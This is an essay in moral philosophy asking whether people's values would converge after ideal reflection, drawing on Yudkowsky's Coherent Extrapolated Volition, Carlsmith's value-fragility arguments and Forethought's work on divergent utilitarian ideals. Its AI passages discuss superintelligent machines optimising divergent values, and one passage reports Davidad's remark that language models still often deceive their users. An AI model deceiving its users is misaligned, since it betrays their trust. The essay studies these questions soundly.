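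Friends and relatives provide some check on this, because they had less reason to flatter the person they were rating. They wanted similar changes, though to a lesser extent. But people close to someone want more from him than goodness, since they may benefit from his partiality toward them. A daughter might object if her father became so impartial that he gave her inheritance to strangers.

People can also give a fault low priority without approving of it. Somebody who can't sleep for anxiety may want to deal with that first and still think she ought to be kinder. WashU's *Motivations for taking the moral high ground* describes a later study of 952 people, in which Sun and her co-authors asked directly what changes would make people morally better. The most common goal was to become more compassionate. So people can readily name selfishness as a fault when asked, even if they don't plan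 to do much about it. Nearly half wanted to change mainly for their own sake, which suggests that self-interest can give people a reason to become less selfish.

Together, these surveys modestly support the pessimist. They show that most people aren't very troubled by their moral shortcomings, but not that people would still be untroubled after looking at them closely. A better study would measure how people treat strangers, show them the results and the best arguments on each side, give them some weeks to think, and then ask whether they would take a pill that made them care more about strangers. By Gibbard's test, someone who refused would be treating selfishness as more than a taste, because he would object to becoming someone who liked giving.

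### How much divergence would follow

The pessimist can reply that, regardless of how strong this evidence is, some divergence follows by definition if self-interest survives reflection. Bob and Sally would still rank some worlds in opposite orders, however wise they became.

The reply is correct, but it leaves open how much Bob and Sally will disagree about. Suppose that on reflection each wants a comfortable house by the sea, and that once each has one, they agree about how the rest of the world should go. They will disagree if there is only one house, and about almost nothing if there are two. Their rankings differ, but not in the important way the divergence claim requires. If instead each always wants more, they will disagree about every further acre of land. Their rankings differ by definition in both cases, but only the second would justify much pessimism.

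Self-interest also creates disagreement only when a person's own share is at stake. If Bob has to divide money between two strangers, his selfishness gives him no reason to prefer one split over another, and he might be happy to let Sally decide. The equalisers and maximisers in Andreoni and Miller's experiment could still disagree. Given a choice between 40 points for each stranger and 120 for one of them, an equaliser would choose the first and a maximiser the second, though neither would gain anything. Some of the students who split the tokens evenly may have done so only because it was simple, and might change their minds on reflection. But if an equaliser and a maximiser still disagreed after reflection, making them less selfish wouldn't remove the disagreement.

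## A proposal to act on what humanity would want if it knew more

If some disagreements would survive reflection, anyone who hopes to act on everyone's behalf needs a way to find out which ones. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed one for a machine far more intelligent than any person. The machine would predict what people would want after something like idealised reflection, and act where they would agree. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small research group that wanted to make such machines safe, and he thought their programmers had no right to choose humanity's future.

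### What the machine would predict

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would not give him what he wants. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better, and "extrapolation" for working that out.

The machine would also predict what Fred would want if he thought faster, if he were more like the person he wishes to be, and if he had "grown up farther together" with everyone else. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says he decided this because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, then Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

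Extrapolation would treat selfishness in the same way, so the result would depend on whether people stand by their own selfishness.

Growing up together means the imagined people influence one another as they reflect. Yudkowsky hoped this would include the social forces that make people nicer. It could also include conformity, so they might agree partly to fit in. People who dislike that kind of influence could exclude it, because the machine would also take into account which of their own desires and traits they want it to count.

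### How it would measure agreement

Extrapolated wishes have spread when they are hard to predict, as when Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. They are muddled when they contradict each other, as when Fred would not want a banana once he had one, but would complain if he didn't get one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain a wish to Fred as he is now. He would readily agree that he wants box B, so that is a short-distance wish. He would need a long education to accept a medium-distance wish, and he would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

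Coherence means strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

Where wishes conflict, Yudkowsky wants it to be easier to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake greatly, for reasons nobody alive could understand, he thinks that would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it. If people's wishes have a lot of spread, the machine should leave their options open until they decide. If it can't make sense of their wishes at all, it should ask a programmer for help, suspend itself or shut down. Within two days of writing these rules,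 Yudkowsky worried that they might be too rigid, because a strong enough agreement should be able to replace the whole procedure.

The proposal tests whether people would agree and does not assume that they would. When people asked how the machine would force people's wishes to cohere, Yudkowsky answered that it wouldn't, and that humanity might turn out not to want anything coherent. He did allow the machine a limited search if it found no agreement at first. It could extrapolate further or try the steps in a different order before giving up. This makes the test a little easier to pass, but if people agree under one order and disagree under another, their agreement may be a product of the method.

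Coherence is also much easier to achieve than convergence. Imagine a thousand egoists who each want to own the same estate but, if they can't have it, would slightly prefer it to become a hospital rather than a casino. Their rankings differ because each puts a different owner first. Each egoist's claim has one supporter and 999 opponents, but everyone prefers the hospital to the casino, and the machine could act on that preference. Yudkowsky similarly says that the wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. Selfish wishes might therefore have little effect on the result, even if they all survived reflection.

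### A selfish majority

However, selfish people's wishes don't always cancel out. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20 per cent of people would turn out to be kind. The other 80 per cent would not vote to harm themselves, but they might agree to let anyone with computing power use it however they like, even to create and torture conscious beings. The majority would lose nothing under this rule. They might also vote to exclude the kind minority from later decisions. Yudkowsky admits that his proposal doesn't rule this out.

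In this case agreement harms beings who have no vote, so it matters whose wishes the machine includes. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of the proposal, asks why it should include only living humans and leave out animals, the dead and people who might have been born. Wherever the programmers draw the line, they impose some of their own values. Yudkowsky's answer is to begin with the people alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. This would work well if most people turned out to be kind, but a selfish majority would have little reason to include anyone else.

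The programmers could protect outsiders by writing a list of rights into the machine. Yudkowsky decided against this because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He also asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building such a machine and were sincerely afraid of making a mistake. They would not accept advice to give up Islam, but they might agree to extrapolate everyone's wishes, because they would expect everyone to come to accept Islam. People with opposed values can thus accept the same procedure when each side expects to be proved right, though at least one side will be disappointed.

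Yudkowsky's remaining safeguard was a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. The judge could prevent an outcome that would horrify most people today. But a judge who shared the majority's indifference to the tortured beings would have no reason to object.

### The argument from a shared human nature

In 2004 Yudkowsky thought most people probably wanted to be better than they were, but he admitted he was relying on intuition. Four years later he gave a stronger argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, an essay based on work by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides.

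Complex biological machinery needs many genes that work together. Suppose a new emotion requires six genes, and one person in ten carries each of them. If people inherit the genes independently, the chance of having all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Even someone who had all six would be unlikely to pass them all on, because sexual reproduction mixes the parents' genes. Natural selection therefore has almost no opportunity to favour the emotion.

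Complex machinery has to evolve in small steps. One gene becomes nearly universal because it is useful on its own. A second gene that works well with the first can then spread, and so on until almost everyone has the whole set. Men and women can still differ, because both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both designs and a few genetic switches determine which one develops. If sympathy, anger and a sense of fairness depend on complex machinery in the brain, nearly every human should have them, so everyone would start reflecting with much the same equipment.

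In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky compares a person's morality to a computation whose result the person doesn't yet know. A man who believes that abortion is wrong may be mistaken about what a fetus can perceive, or confused about what a person is. A religious upbringing that he thinks he has put behind him may also still influence him. If he corrected these mistakes, he might find that his own values permit abortion.

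When a man who thinks abortion is wrong argues with a woman who thinks it is right, their disagreement is moral because each expects most people to agree with them after hearing the same facts and arguments. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible and another built to make pencils have nothing to disagree about, because no argument could lead either to change its aim. Yudkowsky warns against thinking of other people as if they were such machines just because we dislike their arguments. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that people would agree.

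Yudkowsky then applies the idea to psychopaths. If a psychopath would take a pill to make himself care about other people once he knew all the relevant facts, *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* counts him as sharing our moral frame of reference, even though he feels no sympathy now. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill himself if he learned his own ability to care was damaged. He accepts that some psychopaths might refuse, as Gibbard's coherent Caligula presumably would.

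The test usefully distinguishes what someone feels from what he would choose to feel, but nobody knows how psychopaths would answer. One commenter on the essay thought many ordinary people would take the opposite pill and stop caring about others if there were few social consequences. Another asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay man that he would change his sexual orientation if fully informed. This is a good objection to treating every unusual trait as damage that its owner would want to repair.

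A third reader said his highest goal was his own happiness, and he helped his friends because it made him happy. When someone asked whether he would take a pill that made him a happy sociopath, he found the question difficult, but decided the sociopath would be a different person whose happiness he might not care about. Although he calls himself an egoist, he seems to value caring about people for more than the pleasure it brings him.

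### The same drives in different strengths

Even if everyone has the same mental machinery, they can want different things. All humans feel hunger, but each person's hunger makes them want food for themselves. Evolution can also produce large differences in degree. Nearly everyone has two legs, but some people's are much longer, because a gene that slightly adjusts existing machinery can be useful on its own. The large differences in altruism that economists have measured are therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's argument.

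Phil Goetz, writing on the same website in 2010, thought human values differ much more than Yudkowsky supposed. Two people may work equally hard for a promotion, one because she wants the status and the other because he wants the salary. They appear to share a goal but want different things for their own sake. Goetz argued that a creature's only real values are those it acts on. He drew on the behaviour of rich people, who have more freedom to do what they like, and on differences between men and women. He said his basic preferences were mostly about his own well-being and could not be true or false.

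Readers made the common objection that people's actions reveal little about what they would value after reflection. Rich people are still worth studying as a test of saturation, but they aren't typical, because people who care a lot about money or status may be more likely to become rich.

Differences in strength are central to a more detailed objection in *Valence & Normativity* (2023) by Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher. Byrnes thinks the brain assigns each thought a positive or negative value, which he calls its valence. These values ultimately come from innate drives, such as the drives to avoid pain, be admired and relieve others' suffering. The brain learns to attach value to ideas connected with these drives, so someone may come to like the idea of justice because they associate it with compassion or revenge. When people reason about morality, they call up many such thoughts,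 notice that some of them conflict, and feel their preferences shift.

Byrnes accepts that nearly everyone has the same kinds of drives, but thinks their relative strengths vary a great deal. One person may badly need admiration and feel only mild compassion, while another may be the reverse. Moral questions often require people to choose between such feelings, so he expects people in general, and not only unusual cases such as sociopaths, to reach importantly different conclusions after reflection.

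For example, suppose Ruth and Omar are each deciding how to leave a fortune to their city. They know the same facts and agree on how far each option would relieve suffering and how much admiration it would bring. But Ruth gives compassion and status illustrative weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while Omar reverses them.

| Use of the money | Compassion | Status | Ruth's score | Omar's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
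| Anonymous clinic | 8 | 1 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Smaller clinic with the donor's name on it | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Concert hall with the donor's name on it | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| The money is lost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ruth and Omar rank the first three options in opposite orders, although neither has made a mistake. Both put the smaller clinic second and agree that losing the money would be worst. Yudkowsky's machine could therefore prevent the loss on their behalf, but choosing what to build would be harder.

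The size of the difference in weights also matters. Anyone who gives compassion a weight above about 0.57 will prefer the anonymous clinic to the concert hall, and anyone who gives it less will prefer the hall. Two people at 0.55 and 0.60 would disagree, but neither would lose more than 0.4 points if the other got their way. If Ruth and Omar faced the same choice, Ruth would lose 1.8 points by getting the hall and Omar would lose 3.8 by getting the clinic.

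Omar might decide on reflection that he cares too much about being admired. But if he cared half as much about status and just as much about compassion, he would still choose the concert hall. He would have to cut his concern for status by more than two-thirds to prefer the anonymous clinic. Whether he would want to change that much depends on what he thinks of his own vanity, and in Byrnes's account that judgement comes from the same drives. A man who loves admiration may be ashamed of it, since other people don't admire vanity, or he may be proud of his ambition.

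The objection gives a good reason to expect some divergence, but it doesn't establish how much. Byrnes describes his conclusion as a guess. Reflection could reduce the effect of differences in the strength of people's drives if they came to see some of those drives as bad guides to what matters, or increase it if they built general principles around their strongest feelings.

### Whether one person has a single endpoint

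Byrnes also doubts that one person's reflection must lead to a particular conclusion. People's views about how to reason can change while they are reasoning, whereas a set of axioms fixes which theorems follow from it. Suppose Ruth reads an argument that moral intuitions are mostly prejudice. She stops trusting hers, so when she later reads a story that appeals to them, it has little effect. If she had read the story first, she might have decided to trust her intuitions and rejected the argument. The order in which she reads them can therefore change which view she reaches, and either view gives her a reason to keep it.

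This path dependence could make small accidents important. Yudkowsky accepts that a bird singing outside a programmer's window might affect humanity's future. In his proposal, this unpredictability counts as spread, so the machine should avoid deciding matters on which a person could go either way. If people have too much spread on most important questions, the machine will have very little to act on.

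People's current values may also be a poor guide to the values they would reach on reflection. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) suggests that when people have to restate their values using new concepts, similar values might move far apart, because small differences affect how people restate them. Values that seemed very different might turn out to refer to aspects of the same thing. So Ruth and Omar could end up closer together than two people who agree about everything today.

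Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons it can't explain to the present Carlsmith, who would prefer a world of happy puppies. It is unclear whether the being has discovered what Carlsmith really values or has become something alien to him. People start with a tangle of conflicting feelings and habits, which reflection is supposed to turn into a set of values, so Carlsmith has no single fixed aim that he could check the being against.

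Something must therefore determine which kind of reflection counts. Carlsmith could use the method he trusts now, but his views about methods might conflict or be mistaken. He could use the method he would choose after ideal reflection, but then he needs to know which reflection is ideal. This is like asking a group to use the best voting system to choose its voting system. Checking each step with further reflection doesn't help either, since each check could itself be checked.

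Carlsmith accepts that different methods of reflection might still lead to the same values. Even if they don't, his possible future selves could agree on a lot. Hardly any of them would want to spend eternity eating bricks or torturing cats. But he doesn't think he is bound to accept the values of any of them, so his present self may have to make some choices that reflection can't settle.

This affects how we should measure divergence between people. Suppose we could run Ruth's reflection a hundred times, changing the order of her books and conversations, and do the same for Omar. If Ruth always ended up near one set of values and Omar near another, we could say that they diverge. But if both could end up almost anywhere in the same wide range, the values Omar reached in one run might be no further from Ruth's than the results of two of her own runs are from each other. Ruth would then have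 no special reason to fear the values Omar might reach, though she might have reason to worry about where her own reflection would lead.

Selfishness would make this comparison less reassuring. Ruth's possible future selves might disagree about art, animals and the best kind of society, but many of them could still want good things for Ruth in particular, while few of Omar's would. Path dependence might therefore blur the differences between people's impersonal values while leaving their self-regarding preferences opposed. The pessimist would still need to show that these preferences survive reflection and don't saturate, but not that each person has a single endpoint.

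### Convergence without moral realism

Some people expect convergence without relying on moral facts that exist independently of us. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks there is about a 75 per cent chance that a substantial share of all possible minds, including ours, would end up wanting roughly the same things. One reason is that reflection often seems to bring people to conclusions that their earlier selves would have found persuasive. The writer is also more likely to move towards the views of intelligent people who have thought about a question at length than to expect them to move towards the writer's. If someone else were to control the universe, the writer would care more about whether they would try hard to work out what was right than about their present opinions.

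To show how different minds might come to share some values, the writer imagines one society that wants as many paperclips as possible and another that wants staples. Both might forbid theft and use resources efficiently to make more of what they want. But these shared values are only means, and each society would still want to turn the other's staples or paperclips into its own product.

The writer gives a 45 per cent chance that human morality will converge on something that some aliens would also reach, 40 per cent that each human will end up with significantly different values, and 15 per cent that many humans will agree on something peculiar to humans. The last possibility gets a low figure because it requires human minds to be unusually similar. But humans are a single species with much the same brain machinery, so that similarity doesn't seem very surprising. The overall figure of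 75 per cent is higher partly because it includes cases where different minds reach a shared aim through bargaining. A commenter objected that people who make a deal have not converged, since they may still want different things.

The long trend towards liberal values can't settle whether human values would converge on reflection, because people may have come to agree for reasons other than good arguments. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* concludes that moral realists who appeal to such trends need a detailed history of how moral views changed, as does anyone who expects convergence without relying on moral realism.

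A more recent argument is about whether "good" is a natural concept, meaning one that very different learners would discover because it captures a real pattern. In *Dialogue* (2026), the AI researcher known as Davidad says that recent language models have grasped such a concept and don't merely mirror human values. He compares it to integration in mathematics, which aliens would probably discover too. The other speaker replies that neither humans nor models have found a natural concept of good. Models give contradictory moral answers depending on how people phrase the question, and if morality were like integration, we should have a standard definition and classes of solved problems by now. Davidad answers that people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone formally defined an integral.

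Davidad accepts that models still often deceive their users, but he thinks they can understand goodness without reliably acting on it. His confidence comes partly from long conversations with them, which the other speaker considers poor evidence. Even if the models agreed about what is good, this would be weak evidence that learners with different origins would reach the same concept, because the models learned from much the same human writing.

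## Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of bliss

Edith and Frank want nothing for themselves. They are classical utilitarians, who think the best world is the one with the most happiness after subtracting the suffering, and either would give up a comfortable life to increase the total. They agree on all the facts, and they agree that if anyone ever gains control of distant galaxies, the matter and energy there should go into producing as much happiness as possible. But Edith thinks the best possible experience is a deep calm, and Frank thinks it is the same calm with a faint edge of excitement.

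If two utilitarians want different universes, selfishness can't be the reason. Carlsmith raises this case briefly in *An even deeper atheism* and credits it to Carl Shulman, who introduced the word "hedonium" for whatever arrangement of resources produces happiness most efficiently. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians who split on reflection into supporters of hedonium-1, hedonium-2 and so on. He asks whether each group would then see the others' universes as almost worthless.

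### How a small difference could matter

Carlsmith starts from Yudkowsky's argument about machines. Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile, because a good future has several ingredients and losing just one could leave it worth almost nothing. A machine that accounted for everything about a good life except boredom might replay a single excellent experience for ever. If it ignored contact with reality, it might put everyone in experience machines. If it ignored consciousness, it might build a thriving civilisation in which nobody felt anything. Yudkowsky sometimes goes further and suggests that small random changes to an exact description of worthwhile happiness would make the value fall off rapidly.

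Carlsmith looked for a formal argument behind this, and the closest he found was a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. For someone living off a forest, sweetness is a fair guide to nourishment, because most of the sweet things there are ripe fruit. For someone who can have anything a chemist could make, it is a terrible guide. Carlsmith's version, called extremal Goodhart, applies the same thought to values:

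1. Two sets of values can agree closely about the options people normally face.
2. A very powerful agent chooses from a vastly larger set, including options nobody has ever considered.
3. Across that larger set, the agreement breaks down.
4. When the agent finds the option that scores highest on its own values, this is therefore no evidence that the option scores well on yours. You should expect about as much value as you would get from matter arranged at random, which is close to none.

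Carlsmith says this argument isn't airtight, and its defenders need to explain when and why the third step happens. But he also notices that machines don't appear in any of the steps. Some of his friends would be happy with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss or experience machines. If they would still endorse that on reflection, Yudkowsky's argument seems to put them in the same position as a machine whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips.

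One reply is that people share bodies, genes and ways of thinking with each other but not with a machine. Carlsmith accepts this but says nobody has shown that these similarities are enough, since the argument sets no lower limit on how small a ruinous difference can be. He makes the same point about how values develop. Nate Soares, who works at the institute Yudkowsky founded, expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of makeshift parts, whose final aims will depend on how they happen to resolve their inner conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad aims. If an engineer is wrong about steel, her bridge will fall down, but she gets no such correction for wanting the wrong thing. Carlsmith replies that human minds are tangles too, and that reality doesn't correct their aims either.

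Carlsmith adds selfishness only later, as a more mundane reason to worry. His argument up to this point would apply even if everyone were unselfish.

### Agreement on familiar cases

Two people might get along for a lifetime without finding out that they would want very different universes. Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, explains this by comparing happiness to physical strength. People with a strong grip usually have strong arms, but the person with the strongest grip probably won't have the strongest arm. Similarly, Scandinavians come top when surveys ask people to rate their lives between the worst and best possible, while Latin Americans come top when surveys ask how much positive emotion people feel. Two people who learned the word "happy" from the same everyday examples will agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, but they may disagree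 about whether it is happier than Finland. Until someone asks, neither has reason to suspect that they mean slightly different things by the word.

Alexander thinks moral theories work the same way. Almost all of them condemn stealing from the poor and approve of giving to charity, because people judge a theory by whether it gives the right answer in such cases. He compares the theories to railway lines around San Francisco that share a track and then run to opposite ends of the map. He jokes that with unlimited power, a utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious believer would have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone.

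Those theories differ in obvious ways, so Carlsmith adds a pair that seem much closer, classical and negative utilitarianism. Negative utilitarians want to minimize suffering and, in the strictest version, want nothing else. They tend to think like classical utilitarians and write for the same blogs, and both groups would welcome a better anaesthetic. But Carlsmith says that with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would seek bliss and negative utilitarians would seek nothingness.

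In this example, the classical utilitarian has more to lose than the strict negative utilitarian. A universe of pure bliss contains no suffering, so the negative utilitarian would object only that an attempt to build it might go wrong. But if the negative utilitarian decides, the classical utilitarian loses nearly everything. Carlsmith notes in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, a follow-up essay from August 2024, that people whose main concern is suffering can be fairly content with a universe of paperclips or rocks.

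### What utilitarianism leaves open

Edith and Frank hold the same theory, but Forethought argues that this doesn't guarantee they would agree after enough thought. Two people who had reasoned their way to classical utilitarianism would still need to agree on what happiness is, and on which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently. The second question is partly factual, and research might answer it. They would also need to agree on which experiences are best, including a vast range that no human has ever had. Forethought calls these choices free parameters of ethics, like those it finds in the method of reflection itself. People who aren't utilitarians have more of them. They have to decide whether anything matters besides wellbeing, how to trade one good against another, and how quickly the value of each good diminishes as there is more of it.

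If moral facts exist independently of us, they might determine these parameters. For example, people who have a very good experience might learn from it how good it is. Forethought thinks that without such facts, shared human preferences are much too vague to determine the parameters. It compares agreeing on them to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack. It concludes that a popular middle position, that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or machines, is less plausible than it seems.

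Forethought's comparison with walkers who set out together treats reflection as a partly random walk. Even a weak pull towards a common point can stop such walkers from moving ever further apart. Suppose Edith and Frank set out from the same spot and each takes one-metre steps in random directions. Their typical distance apart is the square root of twice the number of steps, so it is about 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 metres after 10,000. If each also moves one per cent of the way towards the same tree before every step, their typical distance apart levels off at about ten metres.

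So a very weak influence is enough to prevent endless drift if they share it and it never stops. Human biology might be such an influence even if there are no moral facts. But people might weaken it, since Forethought expects some of them to alter their minds with advanced technology and to take advice from differently trained AI systems. Whether ten metres is close enough depends on how much worse Frank considers a universe ten metres from his ideal. Forethought assumes that almost any distance is too much, and its case against a purely human convergence relies heavily on this.

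Edith might also change her attitude to the disagreement. Suppose she learns that she prefers calm only because her happiest childhood memories are of a quiet lake. She could decide that this is no reason to fill galaxies with calm, and come to regard both kinds of bliss as equally good. Carlsmith mentions that people might deliberately avoid conclusions that depend on such accidents when they reflect, but he describes this as another convenient hypothesis that still needs evidence.

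### How much Frank loses

Suppose Edith and Frank still differ after all this and Edith gets to choose. How bad her choice is for Frank depends on how their scores for possible futures are related, and a few simple models give very different answers.

In the first model, Edith and Frank each give every option a score, and the scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Their scores have a correlation of 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Both measure scores in standard deviations above the average option. If Edith picks her favourite from a million options, it will score about 4.9 for her. Frank's score for it will on average be nine-tenths of hers, or about 4.4, and will usually fall within half a point of that. They will probably have different favourites, as in Alexander's example of grips and arms. But Frank's own favourite would have scored about 4.9 for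 him, so he has lost only about half a point, whereas an option picked at random would have given him roughly zero.

Searching harder makes little difference. With a trillion options, Edith's favourite would score about 7.1 for her and 6.4 for Frank. The gap has grown from 0.5 to 0.7, but his score is still nine-tenths of hers. Even very intense selection therefore doesn't destroy agreement by itself. The extremal Goodhart argument works only if the relationship between their scores changes when the options become extreme.

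More generally, if Edith's and Frank's scores never differ by more than one point on any option, her choice can't be more than two points worse for him than his own favourite. She rates her favourite at least as highly as his, and at worst he rates hers one point lower than she does and his own one point higher. So Frank can lose a lot only if they disagree widely about at least one option, possibly one that neither has ever thought about.

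The second model has the same correlation of 0.9 but a much worse result. Suppose Edith and Frank value mostly the same things, but one option in 10,000 also has a feature that is worth about 32 points to Edith and nothing to Frank. Another one in 10,000, chosen independently, has a feature that only Frank loves. Their scores are identical for nearly all options, so they could compare scores for years without finding a disagreement. But among a million options, about a hundred have the feature Edith loves, and she will choose the best of those. It scores about 34 for her and 2.4 for Frank, who could have had 34 from his own favourite.

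The third model is about dividing resources. Suppose there are 100 units of matter, and each can produce one unit of either calm bliss or excited bliss. Frank gets nothing from Edith's universe if he thinks calm bliss is worthless, but he gets the equivalent of 95 units of excited bliss if he thinks calm bliss is 95 per cent as good.

| Model | Edith's favourite, scored by Edith | Edith's favourite, scored by Frank | Frank's favourite, scored by Frank |
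|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scores, correlation 0.9, a million options | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Rare private features, correlation 0.9, a million options | 34 | 2.4 | 34 |
| 100 units of matter, other kind of bliss worthless | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 units of matter, other kind of bliss 95% as good | 100 | 95 | 100 |

The first model is reasonable for choices that combine many modest considerations and resemble choices people have made before. If Edith were running a hospital, or choosing between tax policies for people now alive, her decisions would depend on cost, pain, fairness, convenience and much else, and no single feature would probably outweigh all the others. Frank could then infer a good deal from their past agreement. The second and third models fit better when someone can do almost anything and one narrow feature of an outcome can dominate its value, in which case Frank could infer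 very little from a lifetime of agreement about hospitals.

### Why utilitarians are hard to satisfy

Edith and Frank's own theory pushes them towards the third model. On their view, twice as much bliss is always twice as good, however much there is already. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes its essay on convergence, explains what such views imply. If each parcel of matter adds to the total value separately, some single arrangement must give the most value for a given amount of matter, and the best universe repeats it as often as possible. The arrangement might be as large as a planet with a long history, or just a brief, simple experience of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so using only the Milky Way would achieve a twenty-billionth of what is possible.

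Forethought also expects the best arrangement to be far better than nearly all the others. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the happiness he felt in connection with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Forethought suspects he was exaggerating, but thinks that minds unlike ours could have even better experiences.

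This is some evidence that a few experiences are worth much more than the rest, but not that people disagree about which ones. If Edith and Frank both think bliss is a million times better than ordinary contentment, and each thinks the other's kind is nearly as good as their own, the enormous value of bliss brings them closer together. Both would think nearly everyone else's plans for the galaxies were hopeless, and each would be delighted if the other took charge. The enormous value would drive them apart only if one of them saw it in something and the other didn't.

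If Edith and Frank do disagree about bliss, their similarity makes a deal harder. Forethought borrows Freud's phrase "narcissism of small differences" for people who care about the same things but want to do different things with them. Two believers who want to devote the world to different gods have little to offer each other, though either could make a good bargain with an environmentalist. Some opposed views can share the same resources. If one group wants people to be blissful and another wants them to be wise, they can agree to create people who are both. But calm bliss and excited bliss may be incompatible, so splitting the galaxies may be the best deal Edith and Frank can make.

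Bob, the egoist, might have been easier to live with. If he wants only a comfortable house by the sea, he will leave the rest of the universe to others once he has it. Edith can always use more matter, including Frank's house and perhaps Frank himself, if it would produce more happiness as hedonium. Frank couldn't object to the principle, because he would do the same for his own kind of bliss, but other people certainly could. So a ruler with no self-regarding preferences might still do everyone else great harm, and we can't judge this danger from how selfish people are today.

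### What counts as a small difference

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, questions whether the differences in Yudkowsky's examples are small. In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, she points out that each example leaves out an entire value, such as consciousness. This is like describing a face and forgetting that it has nostrils. A person writing a description from scratch might make that mistake, but a system that has learned from many photographs produces faces that are wrong in many small ways and still look like faces. She expects a learned idea of human flourishing to be similarly imperfect but to lose much less than Yudkowsky fears.

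Grace's point about machines applies even better to people. Edith got her idea of happiness by being happy and by seeing other people happy, not from a list that somebody else had written. Frank got his the same way, and their brains are much alike. Her mistakes, if Frank is right to call them mistakes, are probably in the details of what happiness is like, rather than the omission of some essential part.

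One reader of Grace's post objected that an agent that maximises its own learned model of morality would look for flaws in the model and exploit them. Similarly, a system that can draw a convincing ordinary face may produce something grotesque when asked for the most face-like image possible. This is a good objection if Edith only searches for whatever best fits her present idea of bliss. It is weaker if she knows that her idea is unreliable in strange cases and stays near experiences that she, Frank and others can recognise as good.

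*Formalizing the fragility of values* makes a similar distinction mathematically. Putting a minus sign in front of a set of values changes the description very little, but optimising for the result produces the worst possible world by the original values. Small changes usually have small effects, though. If value falls away smoothly around a single best point and that point moves slightly, the old best choice is still almost as good as the new one. The length of a change to the description is therefore a poor guide to how much the change matters.

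How the parts of an experience combine matters more. Suppose a perfect experience has 20 qualities, such as warmth, clarity and calm, and Edith's version gets each of them 90 per cent right by Frank's standards. If the qualities add up, Frank thinks her version is 90 per cent as good as his. If they multiply, so that a weakness in one spoils the others, he thinks it is about 12 per cent as good (0.9²⁰), and if one quality were missing altogether, it would be worth nothing to him. Yudkowsky's examples, in which one omission ruins everything, would make sense if values multiply. Grace's faces would make sense if values mostly add up, or if the errors are much smaller than 10 per cent.

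People's values probably add up in some ways and multiply in others. A holiday with perfect weather and dull company is still fairly good, so those two qualities roughly add up. But no amount of pleasure would make up for the absence of anyone to feel it, so consciousness seems to multiply everything else. The difference between calm and a slightly more exciting calm seems to add value, as good weather does, rather than multiply it. Frank may disagree after a million years of refining his taste. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls a view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best by its standards, and sees little reason to expect reflection to make people less fussy.

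A fussy person can be wrong to despair of a future that falls far short of the best one. Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote Forethought's essay on convergence with William MacAskill, warned in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* against treating a future as barren because it has only a hundred-thousandth of the greatest possible value. Its joys and discoveries would be real, and it could still be far better than the world today. If Frank thinks calm bliss is worth a hundredth of excited bliss, Edith's universe is a terrible waste by his standards, but it is also the best thing that has ever happened. Her universe would be as worthless to him as one full of paperclips only if he thought calm bliss was worth nothing.

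### Values that refer to other people's values

So far Edith has chosen without any regard to what Frank wants. But a person's values can include a wish for other people to get what they value. If Edith has this wish and Frank changes his mind after a thousand years of reflection, she will want him to get what he now values. In his follow-up essay, Carlsmith calls this attitude niceness, and says that it can fairly easily make fragility false between two people. They don't need to agree about bliss, since one of them wants the other to get some of what that other person wants.

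How well this works depends on the options. In the model with rare private features, a million options will almost never include one with both Edith's feature and Frank's, but a trillion will include about 10,000. The best of these would score roughly 35 for both, while Edith's favourite would score 37 for her and only about 5 for Frank. By choosing the shared option, she would give up less than two points and Frank would gain about 30. She would do it if she cared about a point for Frank only 6 per cent as much as a point for herself. In this case a wider search, which was supposed to make powerful agents dangerous, lets a slightly considerate agent please both people.

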